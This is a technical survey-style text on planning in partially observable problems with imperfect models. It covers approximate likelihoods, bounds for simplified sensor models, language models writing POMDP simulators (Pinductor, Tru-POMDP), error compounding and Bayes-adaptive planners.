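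*Approximate Bayesian Computational methods* (2011) cites a proof that the bias doesn't build up over time if the hidden state mixes well, which roughly means that the state soon depends very little on where it started. This condition fails in Battleship, where the ships never move. We can also use near matches to estimate unknown parameters of the model, but according to *Parameter Estimation in Hidden Markov Models with Intractable Likelihoods* (2013), a fixed tolerance makes the estimates settle on slightly wrong values however much data there is.

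### Estimating ratios with a classifier

A classifier can estimate how well a state fits an observation without any tolerance. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes the standard method. One half of the training data consists of genuine pairs, each a state and an observation simulated from it. The other half consists of states and observations paired at random. The classifier learns to output the probability $d$ that a pair is genuine. For the best possible classifier,

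$$\frac{d}{1-d} = \frac{Z(o \mid a,s')}{m(o)}.$$

If the output is 0.9 for one particle and 0.5 for another, the ratios are 9 and 1. If the particles had equal old weights, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. As before, $m(o)$ cancels. *SLICE* (2026) uses the same cancellation to compare two settings of a simulator.

The classifier can also choose among several candidate states for one observation, which is the reverse of VOiLA's test. Miller, Weniger and Forré (2022), in *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference*, point out that the ratio estimated this way contains an arbitrary factor that depends on the observation. The factor does not affect the normalized particle weights, but it prevents a useful check on the belief. With the two-way classifier, the average ratio over the predicted particles estimates $\Pr(o \mid b,a)/m(o)$. An average of 0.001 means the observation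 is a thousand times less probable under the agent's belief than in the training data as a whole, so the belief may be wrong. The unknown factor makes this average meaningless, so Miller and colleagues remove it by adding the option "none of these states" to the test.

They also describe a way to check the estimated ratio using only samples. For a chosen state, they weight observations from the whole data set by the ratio, then train a second classifier to distinguish these weighted observations from ones simulated for that state. If the classifier can tell them apart, the ratio is wrong.

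Neural networks can also learn the likelihood or the posterior distribution over states, as *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains. Learning the posterior is awkward for a POMDP because the posterior depends on the belief before the observation, and that belief changes at every step. A learned ratio or likelihood can be used with any prior belief.

With limited data, all these estimates contain errors of unknown size, especially for observations unlike those in the training set. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) notes that the approximation error of learned filters is hard to control.

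### A guarantee for simplified observation models

There is a guarantee for a narrower problem, in which the designer has an accurate observation density that is too slow for planning. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, consider a planner that uses a cheaper density $q$ in its search. The agent still updates its real belief with the original $Z$. They measure the distance between the two models separately for each state:

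$$\Delta(s) = \int \big|\,Z(o \mid s) - q(o \mid s)\,\big|\,do.$$

The distance is 0 if the models agree and 2 if they never produce the same observations. For example, if a worn boiler rattles with probability 0.8 in the original model and 0.75 in the simplified one, the distance is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1.

For any policy $\pi$, the values under the two models then satisfy

$$\big|V^{\pi,Z}(b) - V^{\pi,q}(b)\big| \le \sum_{i} V_i^{\max}\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\Delta(s_i)\big],$$

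where $i$ runs over the future steps, $V_i^{\max}$ is a limit on the size of the total reward from step $i$ onwards, and the average is over the states that the policy reaches in the simplified model. If the agent passes once through a state with a distance of 0.1 while the remaining reward is at most 100, the value changes by at most 10. A similar bound holds for each action value.

The designer has to compute the distances in advance. In a test, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues spread 2,048 sample states over the map and estimated the distance at each from 256 observations, drawn from an equal mixture of the two models. During planning, the planner averages the stored distances near each particle, weighted by the transition density. It can add up the bound through the tree like a second reward and never has to evaluate the slow model. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues also prove that the estimated bound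 holds with high probability if the planner uses enough particles and sample states.

The test was a version of Light-Dark in which a robot can locate itself precisely near six beacons. Near the beacons, the original sensor model combined 1,126 bell curves, and the simplified one used a single curve. Planning with the simplified model was much faster, even including the time spent computing the bound. The distance between the two models near the beacons was only 0.07 to 0.12, but a robot that spent its first five steps there would accumulate a bound of about 47, which is large in a task where reaching the goal is worth 100.

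A cautious planner can choose the action with the best guaranteed value, which is the estimated value minus the bound. In the test, this rule tended to keep the robot away from the beacons, where it could have found its position, because the two models differ only there. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* extends the bounds to risk-averse planners, which give more weight to the worst outcomes, and uses them to discard actions early.

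The guarantee requires numerical densities for the transitions and for both observation models, so it doesn't cover VOiLA, which has only a sampler for the transitions and an unnormalised score for the observations. For the robot looking for the jerry can, the original model would also have to describe the real laser scanner, and nobody knows the exact density of its readings.

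## Models built with language models: what an incorrect simulator costs

A gripper moves along a row of three columns and has to sort six numbered blocks into one tower. It sees only the stack in front of it and the block it is holding, and it doesn't know which column it is at. VOiLA could learn its models from a physics engine that revealed the true state. Here the planner starts without a simulator. It has a short description of the task and recordings of the actions, observations and rewards from 15 solved episodes, but not the hidden states.

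*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests a method named Pinductor on this task, which the paper calls Block. In Pinductor, a large language model writes the POMDP as a computer program, which an ordinary planner then uses as its simulator. One rule in the program for picking up a block covers all of the problem's 105,840 states, whereas a table of transition frequencies from 15 recordings would be empty for nearly all of them.

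### From recordings to a program

The language model receives the description, the recordings and an interface that fixes the form of states, actions and observations. In this interface, for example, a state contains three stacks, the gripper's column and the held block. The language model then writes four pieces of code, which sample an initial state, sample the next state, predict the observation and calculate the reward.

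To test a candidate program without knowing the hidden states, Pinductor runs a particle filter on the recordings. It draws particles from the program's initial states, moves them with the recorded actions and predicts an observation for each. The observation code is usually deterministic, so a small mistake in it could give the real observation a probability of zero for every particle. Pinductor therefore gives partial credit, with the weight

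$$w = e^{-d(\hat o,\,o)/\kappa},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the predicted observation $\hat o$ and the real one, and $\kappa$ is a constant. In the grid worlds that Six and colleagues also used, the agent sees eight cells besides its own. With their settings, a particle that gets one of the eight wrong has 13% of the weight of a perfect match.

These weights replace the observation density $Z$. They are a gradual version of the near matches in approximate Bayesian computation. A person has to write the distance function for each family of tasks, which took a few lines of code. Nobody estimates $\kappa$ from the sensor's actual noise, so the agent's confidence depends partly on an arbitrary setting.

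Pinductor scores a program by averaging the logarithms of the particles' weights at each step and summing over all steps. It takes the average after reweighting the particles, which raises the scores of vague programs. Suppose one particle in ten predicts the observation perfectly and the others are far off. Nearly all the weight goes to that particle, so the step scores close to 0, the best possible value. The usual measure of fit, the logarithm of the average weight, would be ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3.

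The language model then receives the program's score, its worst predictions and the situations where candidates predict different next states, and writes revised versions. The UCB1 rule from POMCP determines which candidate it revises next. After several rounds, the agent acts with one of the best programs, using the same particle filter and a search over beliefs. The language model revises the program again after each episode.

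### Results in small environments

Six and colleagues tested Pinductor, using Qwen 3.6 Plus as the language model, on five grid worlds, on Block and on MineSweeper at three sizes. They compared it with POMDP Coder, from *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025). POMDP Coder also has a language model write the programs, but it receives the true states after each episode. DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method, started with the same recordings and then trained for 1,000 episodes, while Pinductor had three. The last column gives the results for a correct, hand-written model used with Pinductor's filter and planner.

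| Task | Pinductor | POMDP Coder | DreamerV3 | Language model choosing actions directly | Correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Goal in a random corner | 83% | 80% | 97% | 23% | 93% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 83% | 90% | 39% | 10% | 90% |
| Locked door and key | 53% | 70% | 87% | 0% | 100% |
| Four rooms | 80% | 60% | 91% | 10% | 80% |
| Block | 60% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 97% |
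| MineSweeper, 4 × 4 | 67% | 67% | 20% | 67% | 60% |
| MineSweeper, 6 × 6 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| MineSweeper, 8 × 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pinductor's success rates come from 30 episodes per task, so a difference of 25 percentage points from POMDP Coder could easily be due to chance. Only Block shows a clear advantage from knowing the hidden states. On the larger MineSweeper boards, the agent almost always loses even with the correct model. The 6 × 6 board has about 1.9 million possible layouts, and the filter tracks them with 80 particles.

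Six and colleagues describe Pinductor as up to 330 times more sample-efficient than methods such as DreamerV3. This figure compares 1,000 practice episodes with three. Including the ten recordings that both methods received in the grid worlds lowers the ratio to about 78. DreamerV3 had a higher success rate in four of the nine tasks, not counting the 6 × 6 MineSweeper board, where both nearly always lost.

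Much of the knowledge comes from the language model and the task description. Without any description, the average reward fell from 0.59 to 0 in the lava world and from 0.43 to 0.13 in the four rooms. With a smaller language model, Qwen3 14B, the agent succeeded in 10% of episodes in the lava world and never opened the locked door. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Qwen 3.6 Plus. The first draft is rarely enough. With a single request to the language model and no revisions, the agent succeeded in 8% of lava episodes, compared with 83% for the full method.

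### A fatal error and a harmless one

Because the models are programs, Six and colleagues could compare them with the real environment in every state. In Block, 19 of the 30 test episodes ran a program with exactly the right transitions, and the agent solved 95% of those episodes. It solved none of the other 11, whose programs all contained the same mistake. In the real environment, the gripper stays where it is when it moves left from the first column. In these programs, it reappears at the third column, and moving right from the third column takes it to the first.

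The recordings could not have ruled this out, because they never show the gripper pushing against the end of the row. The mistake affects one sixth of all state-action pairs, but it makes plans fail because the nonexistent shortcut appears to save a move, so the planner chooses it whenever the gripper has to get from one end to the other. More experience didn't reliably help. Two of the ten runs kept the mistake in all three episodes, and three others started with a correct program and acquired the mistake during revision.

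In the lava world, half of the final programs were also wrong, but their average reward was 0.46, compared with 0.51 for the correct ones. The wrong programs treated lava as a wall, whereas in the real environment stepping into lava ends the episode without a reward. Under either rule, stepping towards lava is a bad move, so the best action is the same in every state.

### Tru-POMDP: a language model that supplies the hypotheses

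A household robot told to "prepare something for breakfast" has a model of how drawers and cupboards work, but it is uncertain which food the person wants and where that food is. In *Tru-POMDP*, Tang, He and colleagues (2025) wrote the transition, observation and reward rules by hand and used a language model only to generate the belief.

The language model predicts, in turn, which objects the person may want, where each should go, and where the ones out of sight may be now. Each chain of predictions becomes a particle, weighted in proportion to the product of the confidence scores along the chain. Suppose the language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to cereal and 0.4 to oatmeal, and for the current location of any cereal it assigns 0.7 to the cabinet and 0.3 to a drawer. With a single destination, the particle for cereal in the cabinet has a weight of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the robot opens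 the cabinet and finds no cereal, it removes this particle, which leaves a total weight of 0.58.

When the total weight of the remaining hypotheses falls below 0.3, the robot queries the language model for new ones and gives them all the missing weight. If the remaining hypotheses have a total weight of 0.2, the new ones share 0.8. Tru-POMDP treats a large loss of weight as a sign that the right hypothesis was missing, whereas Bayes' rule alone would scale the remaining weights up to sum to 1. POMCP dealt with the same problem in Battleship by moving ships around according to hand-written rules.

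The planner is a version of DESPOT that considers only objects mentioned in the particles. Its rollouts use a simple policy that a language model wrote once in C++, so the search doesn't have to wait for a language model.

Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, each with up to 29 closed storage spaces. It succeeded more often than every method they compared it with. When a task involved three or more unknown objects, two standard methods in which the language model chooses the actions succeeded less than 20% of the time, or about 40% with more detailed instructions. A tree search that called the language model during its simulations exceeded the ten-minute limit in every task.

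Both the belief and the search contributed to this result. Performance fell sharply when the planner used only the most likely hypothesis. It fell further when the language model produced all the particles in one answer instead of in three stages. Performance was worst when the language model had the full belief but chose the action without a search.

### Larger problems and real robots

The kitchen tests had perfect perception and actions that never failed. A language model also helped to generate the tasks, and the generator placed objects according to common sense, whereas a real household may keep its cereal somewhere unusual. The tests therefore favour a planner that relies on a language model's guesses about where things are.

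Curtis and colleagues tested POMDP Coder on a real four-legged robot that had to find an apple in a small room and in a large lobby. From ten demonstrations in each place, POMDP Coder learned that the apple was always on a certain kind of furniture, and the robot searched more efficiently than it did with a uniform belief over the whole space. With the uniform belief, the robot still found the apple in all ten runs in the small room and in eight of ten in the lobby. The robot already had a map and markers for finding its position, and only the apple's location varied. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can write a useful initial belief for a real robot, but it is much weaker evidence that one can write useful models of movement or noisy sensors.

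There is little evidence so far on continuous problems. Six and colleagues tried both program-writing methods on CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and both did poorly. Some programs had sensible equations, but the methods had trouble finding the right constants. In all three projects, people also had to decide in advance what a state contains.

### How errors add up over the horizon

We can bound the loss from an incorrect model if its error per step is small. We assume that, for every state and action, the model's joint distribution of the next state and observation is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most $\varepsilon$. We also assume that rewards are undiscounted and lie between 0 and $R$, and that the reward function and the initial belief are correct.

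Now imagine running a fixed policy in the real world and in the model side by side, starting from the same state. The random draws can be linked so that both runs produce the same next state and observation with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As long as they do, the histories are the same, so the policy chooses the same action in both. After $k$ steps, the probability that the runs have separated is at most $k\varepsilon$. The expected reward on the next step therefore differs by at most $k\varepsilon R$. Adding up over $H$ steps gives

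$$\big|V^{\pi}_{\text{true}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{model}}\big| \le \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} k\,\varepsilon R = \varepsilon R\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, the value can be off by 1.9 out of a possible 20 when $H = 20$, and by 49.5 out of 100 when $H = 100$. A horizon five times as long makes the possible error 26 times as large.

Such results are called simulation lemmas. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first to Kearns and Singh, and cites the quadratic growth as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time in a learned model. The sum above is somewhat pessimistic, because the runs are still together after $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$. Using this figure lowers the bound for 100 steps from 49.5 to 36.6. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) proved a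 bound that is optimal even in its constants.

A small $\varepsilon$ is a strict requirement. A deterministic program that always predicts a robot's position one millimetre too far to the left never predicts the right state, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and the bound is useless. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that when learned models go badly wrong over many steps, the cause is probably single-step errors that were already large in this sense. The faulty programs for Block and for the lava world also have $\varepsilon = 1$, since each is completely wrong in some states, so the bound can't be used to distinguish the fatal mistake from the harmless one.

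### Why planners find the errors

The bound applies to a policy chosen without regard to the model's errors. A planner picks the policy that looks best in the model, and a policy can look best because the model overestimates its value. Suppose 100 policies all have a true value of 10, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, or about 14.9 with a million policies. Searching more policies therefore widens the gap between the chosen policy's estimated and true values, and if some of the overestimated policies are bad, the planner may choose one of them.

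As in sparse sampling, if $B$ is the largest error in any policy's estimated value, the chosen policy is at most $2B$ worse than the best one. In the example with 20 steps, the loss is at most 3.8. With 100 steps the bound is 99, so the guarantee is practically worthless.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in neural networks that predict how a scene will change. In one task, an agent has to get through a door into another room. The planner repeatedly samples action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, and samples new ones near them. Its plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. The networks' own predictions hardly helped to tell the bad plans from the good ones. A second network partly solved the problem by inferring from the predicted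 states what movement must have produced them. Penalising plans that didn't match this movement raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 76%.

The mechanism is the same as in Block, where the planner also found the one place in the model that predicted an unearned reward. Unlike in Block, these planners worked from images and kept no belief, and their models weren't written by a language model.

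*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some errors of this kind are almost unavoidable. For any two transition models of a fully observable problem, if policies can depend on the time step, then either both models rank all policies identically, or one assigns every policy the same value, or the models rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The theorem doesn't show that the difference in value is large or that a planner will ever choose the wrong policy. By the bound above, a model can't reverse two policies whose true values differ by more than $2B$, which for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 0.9 over ten steps and 3.8 over twenty.

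### Putting the unknown model into the hidden state

An agent that isn't sure of its model can add the model's unknown parameters to the hidden state, as *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) describes. The agent learns the model through the ordinary belief update as it acts. The planner then values an action that tests the model in the same way as it values listening for the tiger.

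The parameters take the form of counts. Let $\phi^a_{ss'}$ be the number of times that action $a$ has led from $s$ to $s'$, and $\psi^a_{s'o}$ the number of times that observation $o$ has followed action $a$ and arrival in $s'$. The expected probabilities are

$$\hat T(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{x}\phi^a_{sx}}, \qquad \hat Z(o \mid a,s') = \frac{\psi^a_{s'o}}{\sum_{y}\psi^a_{s'y}}.$$

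After each step, one transition count and one observation count go up by 1. The designer chooses the initial counts to reflect prior beliefs, using larger counts for more confidence. The counts define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities.

The agent doesn't see the states, so it doesn't know which counts to raise. It keeps separate counts for each possibility. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem doesn't know how reliable its hearing is, and starts with 5 counts for hearing the tiger on the correct side and 3 for hearing it on the wrong side. For simplicity, the same two counts apply wherever the tiger is.

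| Heard so far | Tiger on the left: probability, counts | Tiger on the right: probability, counts | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50, 5 and 3 | 0.50, 5 and 3 | 62.5% |
| Left | 0.63, 6 and 3 | 0.38, 5 and 4 | 62.5% |
| Left, left | 0.71, 7 and 3 | 0.29, 5 and 5 | 64.3% |
| Left, right | 0.50, 6 and 4 | 0.50, 6 and 4 | 60.0% |

The agent can't learn anything about how accurate its hearing is from one sound, because it doesn't know whether the sound was right. Two sounds that agree suggest its hearing is more accurate than it thought, and two that conflict suggest it is less accurate.

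The planner no longer relies on a single model, so a policy that works in only one version of the world gets credit only in proportion to that version's probability. In Block, an agent whose belief included both rules for the end of the row could usually find out which was right by moving left three times. If the stack in view changes with every move, the gripper has gone round the end.

With this method, the agent acts optimally for its prior, which may be wrong. The states still have to be known in advance, so the agent can't discover a hidden variable that nobody thought of. Even with experience, its belief may not settle on the true probabilities, because the agent never sees the states it is counting.

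### BA-POMCP and the cost of counting

Exact updates soon become impossible, because different paths through the hidden states lead to different counts, and the number of paths grows exponentially. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2017), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, therefore extended POMCP to this problem. In their planner, BA-POMCP, each particle contains a state and a complete table of counts. To simulate a step, the planner draws a set of probabilities from the counts, uses them to draw the next state and observation, and increases the matching counts. It updates the real belief by rejection sampling, as POMCP does.

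The tables contain

$$|S|^2|A| + |S||A||O|$$

counts, and the planner has to copy a table for every simulation. Katt and colleagues used the example of an administrator who looks after a network of computers that may fail, and who can test or restart one at a time. With six computers there are 64 states, 13 actions and 3 observations, which makes 55,744 counts. With about 200,000 counts, the basic planner needed more than four seconds for 1,000 simulations.

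Three changes made the planner faster. It can draw one model at the start of each simulation and keep it until the end, so it doesn't need to copy or update the counts. It can use the expected probabilities instead of drawing new ones at each step. It can also store only the counts that have changed. Katt and colleagues proved that, as the number of simulations grows, the faster versions approach the same solution as the original. With combinations of these changes, the planner handled up to 5 million counts within five seconds per decision.

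Block would need about 45 billion transition counts. A program describes the same rules in a few lines, but Pinductor acts on one program at a time. It uses disagreement between programs to guide the next revision but doesn't pass that disagreement to the planner. A belief over a handful of candidate programs would combine the two approaches and need far less memory than the tables.

### Simulators that improve during use

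A simulator can also learn from another simulator while the agent is planning. In *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators*, He, Suau and colleagues (2022) start with an accurate but slow simulator and use it to train a fast one. The fast one simulates only the agent's immediate surroundings and uses a neural network to predict influences from outside. Training corrects its errors only relative to the slow simulator, so if the slow one is inaccurate about the real world, the fast one learns the same mistake.

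Before each simulation, POMCP chooses between the fast and the slow simulator with the UCB1 rule, which weighs the fast simulator's estimated error against the extra time the slow one takes. Runs of the slow simulator provide both the error estimate and new training data. The planner mostly uses the slow simulator at first, then uses the fast one more and more often. In a game in which agents compete for chairs, with 1/64 of a second per decision, the combination eventually earned more reward than the slow simulator alone because it had time for more simulations.

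The choice of training data mattered more than the amount. In a traffic control task, He and colleagues trained some networks on data from random actions and others on data collected during planning. The networks trained on planning data did better with much less data, because a planner reaches situations that random actions rarely produce.
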